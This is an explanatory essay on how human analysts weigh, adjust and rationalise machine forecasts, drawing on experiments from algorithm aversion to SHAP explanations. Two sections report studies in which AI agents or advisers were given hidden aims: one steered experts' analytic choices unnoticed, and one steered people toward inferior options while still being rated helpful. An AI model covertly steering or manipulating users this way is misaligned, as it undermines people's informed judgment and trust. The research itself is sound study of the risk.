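The habit gets worse once people have seen the machine fail. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even though it forecasts better than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, summarise earlier experiments from 2015 in which people tolerated an algorithm's mistakes less than a human's, although the human's were larger. Participants thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently, but they credited humans with learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to the rule. A person who believes this will tend to see exceptions that seem to justify overriding the forecast.

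The ceasefire analyst may be tempted to override the forecast because she remembers the machine's last failure. Suppose it gave a coup elsewhere a 30% chance and the coup happened. That failure counts slightly against the machine's overall record, but it isn't a fact about the ceasefire and cannot justify an override.

Many people are willing to follow a machine if they don't remember it failing. Researchers asked 403 people to rank American states by number of airline passengers, with a bonus at stake. Of those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Participants had not seen either option perform, so the gap suggests a preference for their own judgment more than a dislike of machines.

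In 2016 the same researchers recruited 70 American national security professionals, who forecast for a living, and 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars that year, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of the year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by the following July. They then all saw the same advice and could revise their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

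Members of the public gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 30% usual in such experiments, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The public forecast better than the professionals when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, and about equally well when it was labelled as human.

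This experiment is the closest of these to the ceasefire analyst's situation, but its accuracy result rests on only three events. The advice was excellent on Tesla (a Brier score of 0.04), reasonable on Brexit (0.21) and very poor on the cyber sanctions (0.77). It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and the United States imposed them two days before the deadline. On average, the advice scored worse than someone who always answers 50%. The finding that the professionals discount advice is well supported, but three questions can't establish how much accuracy they lose by doing so, because that depends on how good the advice is.

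### Geopolitical forecasters with a machine beside them

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) reports a much longer test, a forecasting tournament that lasted about seven months. The research agency of the American intelligence services recruited unpaid volunteers to take part. They forecast quantities with a published history, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won on a particular day, by assigning probabilities to two to five possible ranges. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. Both groups saw a chart of past values, and one also saw a machine forecast drawn on the chart, with a band showing its uncertainty.

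The volunteers never wrote down a forecast before seeing the machine's, so nobody could calculate each person's weight of advice. Abeliuk and colleagues used the group without the machine as a stand-in, on the assumption that the others would have forecast much the same if they had not seen it. They then modelled each forecast from the machine group as a weighted average,

forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × machine's forecast

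and looked for the α that best explained how the two groups differed on each question at each time.

The average weight people put on their own forecast, α, was 0.86, so the machine's forecast received a weight of about 0.14. The spread of people's forecasts gives a similar estimate. If everyone moves the same share of the way towards a common number, the variance of their forecasts is multiplied by α². The variance was 0.073 in the group without the machine and 0.052 in the group with it, which implies an α of about 0.84.

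That narrowing also suggests that many people moved part of the way toward the machine's forecast, rather than fully adopting or rejecting it. If one volunteer in seven had adopted the forecast and the rest had ignored it, the average weight would still have been 0.14, but the variance would have fallen no lower than about 0.063, and it fell further. This is only a hint, because the figures are averages over many questions and the researchers' model assumed partial movement from the start.

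Volunteers gave the machine's forecast more weight when it confirmed their own view. A forecast counted as confirming if it favored the same outcome as the group and was at least as confident. If an analyst's own forecast is 20%, for example, a machine forecast of 10% would confirm her view, but one of 60% would not. Confirmation raised the machine's weight by about 6 percentage points, a large increase given that the average weight was 14%.

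The researchers divided the volunteers into a more accurate and a less accurate half, using 126 other questions for which no machine forecast existed. When the machine did not confirm the group's view, the better half gave it a weight of about 0.15 and the worse half about 0.07. Confirmation swayed the better half less. They also responded about three times as strongly to how helpful the machine was on a question, measured by the share of unaided people it beat. The worse half's response was too small to distinguish from chance. The better half therefore used the machine more, and more selectively, but these data do not show whether being selective made them accurate or whether accurate people find it easier to recognise a good forecast.

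Giving the machine a weight of 0.14 was defensible, because the machine, which used a standard statistical method to extend the past pattern of a series, was not always better than the volunteers. In simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues, relying more on the machine helped where it was good and hurt at least as much where it was poor. People did well to trust themselves unless they had strong reason to think the machine was better. Preferring machine forecasts that confirmed their own did surprisingly little damage, and nearly all of it came from poor forecasts. When a good model's forecast is close to a person's own, both are probably right, so giving the model more weight changes little.

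An analyst in 2026 can use a machine that forecasts as well as superforecasters, so she has a strong reason to trust it, which most of those volunteers lacked. If she still gave its forecast a weight of 0.14, she would move her own from 20% to about 26%. Such a small change would be hard to defend unless she knew of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the machine had not taken into account.

### Letting people adjust a little

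Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that analysts who can choose whether to use the machine would be more likely to ignore it if they were forbidden to change its forecasts. Such a ban would therefore probably not help a ministry that wants its analysts to use the machine.

In the first study, 288 people with an average age of 22 used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the students had done on a standardised maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model had the same nine facts, and the researchers truthfully told participants that its predictions missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could shift each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose it, and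 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

Those who took the model adjusted its forecasts less than they were allowed to. People with the 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 4.7 percentiles on average. They also predicted more accurately than people given the all-or-nothing choice, mainly because so many in that group had rejected the model.

The researchers required that first group to either adopt or reject the model's forecasts, and about two-thirds rejected them. Another group saw the forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's forecasts. So people on average took a middle course when the experiment allowed one, and the all-or-nothing choice was largely a product of the experiment's rules.

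In later experiments, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. Being able to adjust it also kept people from losing confidence in it after it erred, and over time limited adjustments produced better forecasts than unlimited ones. The ministry could therefore let analysts move any forecast by up to ten points without giving a reason, and require the broken-leg test for larger changes. If the machine's forecast of 60% is exactly right, a ten-point change worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, while a move to 20% worsens it by 0.16.

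### Where human changes improved the forecast

The best evidence for overriding forecasts comes from retail. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with a multinational supplier of consumer goods and one of China's largest online retailers. A machine learning system forecast weekly demand for 1,888 products over 50 weeks ending in April 2020. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements, capping the number of products in the most laborious one. The system forecast 873 products alone. The supplier's forecasters could intervene at the two main steps of a six-step process for 746 products, and they took part in all six steps for the other 269. Each of the 15 forecasters had more than four years' experience and could find out about promotions, stock shortages and changes in marketing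 that the system's data might miss.

The table gives average errors in the final week as a share of actual demand, so 1.00 means an error as large as demand. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Products and forecast horizon | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
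| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

For established products, full human involvement halved the error at a 13-week horizon. At a two-week horizon, intervening at two steps helped, but intervening at all six made no clear difference. For new products, full involvement more than doubled the error at both horizons. This pattern is strong and would surprise most people, but the exact sizes are uncertain because the results come from one week at one company and few of the new products can have had full human involvement.

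Revilla and colleagues argue that people help less with new products than with established ones because they, like the machine, have little history to go on, and they tend to see trends in noise. With an established product, they know what normal demand looks like and can recognise a real disruption. In the ceasefire case, the machine has no record of a war like this one. That is a reason to trust its 60% less, but it does not show that the analyst's own 20% is any better. For a broken leg, she needs a fact that makes a ceasefire more or less likely, as the fuel cut-off does.

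*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) examines how planners behave when a company replaces an older forecasting model with one it calls AI. It reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer making that change. Planners adjusted the forecasts sensibly, lowering those that tended to be too high, raising those that tended to be too low, and making smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved.

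Planners reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, both in the laboratory and at the retailer. The researchers think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report in the journal article that the AI label had no other significant effect in the laboratory. At the retailer, however, planners adjusted AI forecasts more in general. The retailer did not assign its systems at random, so something else about the changeover may explain why planners there adjusted more. These findings do not show whether the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate.

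Much like Meehl, the researchers advise planners to override the forecast only when they know of a special event missing from the system's data, such as a strike at a supplier, a storm or a competitor running short of stock.

Even then, people may misjudge the size of the effect. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a method called Human-Guided Learning. As Walton College's *using automation as a tool in forecasting* explains, the forecaster only tells the system that a special event is coming, and the system estimates the size of its effect. This was more accurate than either letting people adjust the forecast freely or simply combining human and machine forecasts.

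In the terms of the broken-leg test, the person identifies the fact and the machine calculates how far to adjust the forecast. A retailer can do this because it has data on many past promotions and can measure their effect on sales. The ceasefire analyst has too few past fuel cut-offs to do the same, so she has to estimate the factor of five herself. She could still narrow her estimate by counting how many ceasefires held in the few past wars where an outside backer cut off supplies.

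### Keeping the number but losing confidence

Someone who rejects a machine's forecast may still be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. The journal *Decision Support Systems* published the study in August 2026. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player, predicted how much the other had given in return, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw what they believed was an AI's estimate and made a final prediction. The researchers had actually set the estimate themselves, above or below each person's first answer.

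People were less confident after the advice than before it, and confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice. Every participant received conflicting advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have fallen if people had reconsidered their answers without it. The drop in confidence also doesn't mean that the answers got worse.

Some people seem to have decided sensibly when to keep their own judgement. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among participants for whom it was a poor guide. An analyst who has never scored her forecasts doesn't know which group she belongs to, so feeling sure of her 20% estimate is a weak reason to override the machine.

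The finding also shows that weight of advice can miss a change in confidence. A participant who became less confident after seeing the advice but kept the same prediction would score 0, the same as someone who ignored the advice. Participants in the money game gave their prediction and their confidence in it as separate answers, but when the forecast is itself a probability, much of the doubt should be reflected in the number. If the ceasefire analyst can point to no broken leg and the machine's 60% has left her less sure that the ceasefire will hold, she should not report 20%, because she no longer believes it.

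## Accepting the forecast without inventing reasons for it

Suppose the ceasefire analyst finds no decisive fact that the machine missed, and adopts its 60% forecast because its track record is clearly better than hers. Her decision is sound, and her reason for it is honest.

When she writes her memo, her account of the war still supports a forecast of about 20%. Reporting 60% alongside that account would look like a mistake, so to justify the higher number, she adds that hardliners have been gaining ground. She probably believes this as she writes it, which makes the invented reason hard to catch.

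### From a number to a story

She might rationalise the forecast by thinking of a story that reconciles the 60% with her mental model. After a while, the story would feel like the reason she moved to 60%. She would then become more confident, although she had learned nothing about the war since receiving the forecast.

People who meet a contradiction tend to explain it rather than give up one of the claims. In *The need to explain* (2011), Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people a general rule and a fact that broke it. A ceasefire version might be that armies short of ammunition don't attack, but one such army has just attacked. The cautious conclusion is that the rule is sometimes false. In three experiments, participants rated explanations of the exception (here, perhaps, that a general had lost control of a brigade) as more probable than the bare statement that the rule was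 false. This is a logical error, because if the explanation is true then the rule is false, so the explanation can't be more probable.

In *Hidden conflicts* (2012), the same researchers found across five studies that explaining an inconsistency made it harder for people to detect afterwards. Judging which of the events was more surprising did not have this effect. The people who explained the inconsistency had reinterpreted the rule to mean that it holds most of the time. For the ceasefire analyst, the conflict between 20% and 60% was a useful sign that her account might be missing something, but she may stop noticing it once she has put the hardliners in the memo.

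She may also come to believe that she changed her forecast because of the hardliners. The classic evidence that people misreport their own reasons is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from a general theory of what makes a good stocking, as an onlooker would, rather than observing them directly. Almost anyone asked why a ceasefire was collapsing would likewise say that hardliners were gaining ground.

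Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a good objection to the stocking study in a 2014 critical review. Shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and kept whichever pair seemed at least as good as the last. If so, they were judging quality, and position affected only the order in which they judged. The analyst is also better placed than the shoppers because she knows she has seen the machine's forecast, but she may misjudge how much of her change of mind it caused.

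Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided Newell and Shanks's objection by secretly switching what people had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and on some of these trials asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 26% by the most generous count. Their reasons for choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and certain as their reasons for real ones. One man said that he liked earrings, which could not have been why he made his choice, because the woman he had actually chosen was not wearing any.

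Preferences between strangers' faces are weak and quickly formed, but the effects of the trick can last. In later experiments, many people went on to choose the face that the trick had assigned to them. In another study, researchers led people to believe they had taken the opposite side on a political question. Their attitudes shifted, and some of the shift remained a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for that side.

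Explaining an event also makes it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained some event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. The researchers had invented the event, which some participants knew from the start and others learned only after explaining it. Both groups then rated the event as more likely than people who had not explained it did. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in The Transmitter, held that confidence depends much more on how coherent a story is than on the information behind it.

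If the analyst treats the hardliners as separate evidence that doubles the odds of collapse from 1.5 to 3, her probability rises from 60% to 75%, because she has counted both the machine's forecast and the story she used to explain it. If 60% was right, the move to 75% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225, more than twice the effect of a ten-point error.

An invented explanation may also outlast the forecast. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people two case histories of firefighters. The cases suggested to some participants that risk-takers make better firefighters, and to others that they make worse ones. The researchers then told participants that both cases were fictitious. Many kept the belief anyway, and the results suggested that working out a causal explanation was part of the reason. If the machine's forecast falls from 60% to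 30% next week, the analyst loses her only ground for believing 60%, but her explanation about the hardliners is still in her file.

Each of these experiments covers one step in the sequence, and none of them used a machine's forecast. It is reasonable to infer that an analyst would go through the whole sequence, but nobody in these studies observed this directly.

### When an invented reason is useful

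In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman defends inventing reasons for one's actions after the fact. Cushman argues that people often act from habit, instinct or social norms, and that these can contain useful information the person has never put into words. Someone who always avoids a certain street at night may have no worked-out belief about it. By asking what beliefs would make the behaviour sensible, she arrives at "that street is dangerous". This belief was not why she avoided the street, but it may well be true, and she can now use it in planning.

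Cushman was writing about people's own habits and instincts. The argument extends to a machine's forecast if the forecast also contains information that its user can't state, as a forecast from a system with a good record does. It would not extend to the stockings, because a pair's position is unrelated to its quality.

How much can the analyst learn by working backwards from 60%? Suppose she considers three possibilities: hardliners are gaining ground (10% likely before she saw the forecast), the neighbour's payments are late (10%), or nothing special is happening and the machine has mostly applied the failure rate of other ceasefires (80%). Suppose also that the machine would give a figure near 60% half the time in each of the first two cases and a quarter of the time in the last. Bayes' rule then gives

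| Possibility | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliners are gaining ground | 10% | 17% |
| Payments are late | 10% | 17% |
| Nothing special | 80% | 67% |

The forecast has made the hardliner story more likely, so it is worth a phone call. But it has made late payments more likely by exactly as much, and that duller explanation is still the most likely one. The invented reasons are useful as a list of things to check, but writing "hardliners have been gaining ground" in a memo would present a 17% possibility as a finding.

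Philosophers who write about "mindshaping" offer another defence. On their view, people who state a reason commit themselves to behaving in line with it, as well as describing their own minds. Other people can then predict their behaviour and criticise them if they don't follow through. An official who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will feel bound to apply the same standard to the next one. This defence works well when a person's later conduct can make the reason true. The analyst can act consistently with the hardliner story, but that will not make the story true of the war or of the data behind the machine's forecast.

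### A trial with fifty analysts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how far professional analysts notice an AI system's influence on their work. Its *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people commonly assume an expert who delegates work to an agent keeps control of the important choices. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (October 2026), reports a randomised trial of that assumption.

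Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the task. A fictional farming cooperative had offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and about 40% had signed up. Its board had to decide whether to extend the service or close it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%, but had not said what it meant by productivity.

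Analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything, and each choice had two defensible options:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for differences between them
- estimate the effect for enrolled farms, or for the whole membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

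Any one of these could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to bring the matter up and make the strongest honest case for its side, without lying, inventing data or hiding results. It could change position if the data clearly went against it. The analysts did not know the agent had been assigned a side, and none of them guessed.

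The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure productivity. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin effectively determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

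Having a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. After the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst typed, "Okay, let use you recomendation". 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a shorter article on the same site, adds that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the size of the effect.

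Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the other, without letting them look back at the conversation. Most recalled their choices accurately. But 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When rating the final recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident in their result as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 out of 100).

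The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured closure. The planned analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This is weak evidence of an effect, but fifty people are too few to rule out even a large one. The agent also affected the recommendation indirectly, through four earlier choices that mostly determined whether the estimate cleared the threshold. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations using only the sides the coin had assigned on those four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

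The German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration weakens the guarantee that they didn't fit the analysis to the data. This hardly matters for a result as lopsided as 86%, but it is a reason to be more cautious about borderline ones. The trial also used a single task with artificial data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A specialist on one country might be harder to sway.

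Taking the agent away would have had drawbacks too. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which group each report came from found serious flaws in method or coding in the reports of 6 of these 11, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The gap in flaws is too large to be due to chance, but the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

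Real agents tend to favor certain options rather than choose at random. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Several teams using one model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The same could happen to three foreign ministries that all subscribe to the ceasefire analyst's system.

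### Persuasion, deference and rationalisation

The trial's design can't show that experts rationalise. The agent gave good arguments for defensible options. If it convinced an analyst that yield per hectare was the better measure, she was telling the truth when she later gave that argument as her reason. She left out where she heard it, which matters to a reader who thinks he is getting an independent judgment. But the researchers had asked why she chose that option, and most people would answer by giving the argument without mentioning its source.

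Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. Some may well have gone along, since in 39% of the choices analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone who goes along because the agent seems competent, and later gives its argument as the reason she agreed, has rationalised her choice with a borrowed reason. The trial shows that people were influenced without acknowledging it, but not how many rationalised in this way. The ceasefire analyst, who has a 60% forecast with no argument attached, would have to invent her own reasons.

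An analyst is persuaded when an argument about the war changes her mind. She defers when she follows the machine because of its record or apparent competence. Rationalisation often begins as deference and differs only in the reasons she gives afterwards.

| | Persuasion | Open deference | Deference, then rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved her to 60% | An argument about the war | The machine's record | The machine's record |
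| Reason in her memo | That argument | The record | A story about the war |
| The fact in her memo proves false | She moves back | Her memo relied on no such fact | She stays at 60% and finds another fact |
| The vendor withdraws the forecast as a software error | She stays at 60% | She moves back | She should move back, but the story may keep her there |

People can also defer with hardly any thought. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined part of a task and stays in charge of the rest. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions adapted from a test of reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle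 of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents but costs five. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, and did so on more than half the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In later experiments, time pressure made people less accurate and payment for correct answers made them more accurate, but neither stopped them from following the chatbot's mistakes. People deferred to the chatbot more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

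Surrender of this sort can be a reasonable policy. If those two figures held generally, access to the chatbot would raise people's scores as long as it was right on more than 37.5% of questions, the point at which the gains from its right answers (25 × 0.375) equal the losses from its wrong ones (15 × 0.625). An analyst who forecasts less well than a superforecaster may well be right to defer to a machine that matches one. More worryingly, using the chatbot raised people's confidence even after it had led them into errors. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the last step in the ceasefire analyst's rationalisation, although participants could have checked their puzzle answers for themselves, while she can't check her forecast until the 90 days are up.

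Persuasion carries its own risk because the person may not know the adviser's aims. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Each of 233 participants faced three everyday decisions, either about money (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or about feelings (such as how to handle a fight with a close friend). Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

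Some participants had a neutral adviser. For others, the researchers gave the adviser a hidden aim, scored as 100 points for steering the person to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best. A third group's adviser had the same aim plus a set of established manipulation tactics. The advisers with hidden aims raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, and the tactics did not reliably add to the effect. In the decisions about money, 86.8% of people whose adviser had only the hidden aim still called it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose adviser also used the tactics, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral adviser.

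Some people did become suspicious. In an earlier version of the research, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reported that 13.2% of participants with the plain misaligned adviser in the money decisions mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted. With the tactics added, the share was 28.9%, so the tactics may have given the adviser away. The decisions were hypothetical, and these were members of the public in long conversations. Still, it follows that how helpful a machine seems is poor evidence that its advice is good, and an analyst should rely on its scored record instead. (The effects of explanations that a system shows with its predictions are a separate subject.)

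Researchers could separate persuasion, deference and rationalisation by giving analysts altered forecasts without arguments. Each analyst would read a closed file on an unfamiliar conflict, write down a forecast and list every consideration she thought relevant. She would then see a machine's forecast that the researchers had randomly shifted 20 points up or down, revise her own and explain the revision. If analysts who saw the higher number wrote about hardliners and those who saw the lower one wrote about trade, all drawing on the same file, the random shift must have produced the difference in their reasons.

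An analyst surprised by the machine's number might go back to the file and notice a troop movement she had missed, which would be a genuine reason to revise her estimate. The researchers could therefore have half the analysts commit to a revised probability before reopening the file, since a reason found after committing can't have produced the probability. Another group would receive arguments but no number, to measure persuasion. A further group would see the number alongside the machine's record and would be allowed to give "I followed its record" as an explanation. If invented reasons became rare in that group, much of the problem would lie in what analysts think their readers will accept.

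At the end, the researchers would reveal the shift and ask for one last forecast. If analysts who had written explanations moved their forecasts back less than those who had not, the explanations would be making them resist the correction, as with the firefighters. The experiment would need about 93 analysts per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of one group and 30% of the other invented reasons.

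### Checking for invented reasons

The ceasefire analyst can keep a record that makes invented reasons visible. Before she opens the machine's forecast, she should write down her own estimate and her reasons for it, along with the considerations that point the other way and roughly how much each one matters. When she drafts her memo, she marks each reason as either on the list or new. The ammunition shortage was on the list, but the hardliners are new, so she needs evidence for them, such as a dated report or a named source, before she includes them.

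A written list lets her see that she changed her view and what she believed before, but it will not stop her from following the machine. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already stated a preference still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. KIberblick recommends a similar habit to people who work with AI agents, along with recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones they examined themselves. That record would have been useful in the trial, where the agent took a side before the analyst did in 77% of the choices. Her memory is a poor substitute for written notes. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

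She should also ask whether she could have explained the opposite forecast just as easily. If the machine had given 5%, she might have written that both sides were settling into the arrangement and that each quiet month made another more likely. If that explanation is about as convincing as the one about hardliners, and she has no further evidence for either, the hardliner explanation should not change her odds.

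Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this kind of question in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally find more fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Participants showed less of this bias when asked to consider, as they went along, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help.

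The analyst should not look for too many opposing reasons. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then list ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found this difficult and concluded that the actual outcome had been more or less inevitable. Two or three reasons are enough. A colleague who has not seen the forecast could write them, since the analyst already knows which story she is supposed to doubt.

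If the system gives arguments as well as a number, an analyst can ask for the best case for each side before it recommends either. The trial's researchers suggest that agents should present both cases by default, or ask for the user's view first. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and many analysts didn't ask.

Sometimes the explanation involving the hardliners will fail every check, but the machine's record will still justify 60%. The analyst should then write in her working notes that her own account of the war supports about 20%, the machine's record supports 60%, and she cannot yet explain the difference.

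## Using the explanations that come with a forecast

An explanation would make the 60% forecast no longer opaque to the analyst if she could check the reasons it gives against what she knows of the war. Many systems already supply some explanation, such as a list of the inputs that counted most, a statement of what would have changed the forecast, or a few paragraphs of prose. But in most experiments, explanations have made people more willing to follow the machine without making them much better at noticing when it is wrong.

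### What a list of inputs describes

A feature attribution is an explanation that lists how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. SHAP, a common method, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast being explained and the model's average forecast.

Suppose a simple statistical model forecasts whether a ceasefire will collapse based on whether it is less than six months old and whether aid agencies have withdrawn staff. Both are true of the ceasefire the analyst is assessing.

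| Inputs the model has | Its forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% (its average) |
| Young ceasefire | 40% |
| Aid agencies leaving | 45% |
| Both | 60% |

The agencies' departure adds 15 points if it comes first (from 30% to 45%) and 20 if it comes second (from 40% to 60%). SHAP averages over the possible orders and gives it 17.5 points. The age of the ceasefire adds 10 or 15 points, so it gets 12.5. Together they account for the whole 30-point gap. With n inputs, the share of input i is

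φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and f(S) is the forecast from those inputs alone. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

These shares describe how the model behaves, not what causes ceasefires to collapse. Aid agencies leave because they expect fighting. If the minister paid them to return, the model's forecast would fall, but war would be as likely as before.

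The list can also change when neither the forecast nor the world does. Suppose the developers add a third input, whether embassies have cut their staff, and embassies always cut staff when aid agencies do. The new input adds no information, and the model still gives 60%. But the agency and embassy cuts now split the credit and get 8.3 points each, while the age of the ceasefire gets 13.3, so the agency cuts drop from the top of the list to joint last.

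Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) warn of both problems in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*. They also point out that SHAP measures everything against the model's average, which may mean little to the reader. Here the list explains why the forecast is 60% rather than 30%, but the analyst wanted to know why it is 60% rather than 20%.

### When the list contradicts the user

Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union have to judge how likely each newly registered person is to stay involuntarily unemployed for a year or more. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report giving the counsellors a model to help with this judgement. The model used 95 inputs, mostly facts about the person, to produce a probability and a rating of low, medium or high risk. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it.

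From October 2019 to June 2020, 77 counsellors at three job centres saw only the probability and the rating. Another 79, at three other centres, also saw six inputs selected using SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the estimated risk most. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

The researchers studied the group without explanations to find where the counsellors and the model disagreed. One notable disagreement was over college education. The model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk, while the counsellors tended to lower the ratings of people who had it.

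The main results cover 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. Counsellors who saw the list were right less often than those who didn't, by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six inputs and about 14 points when it was.

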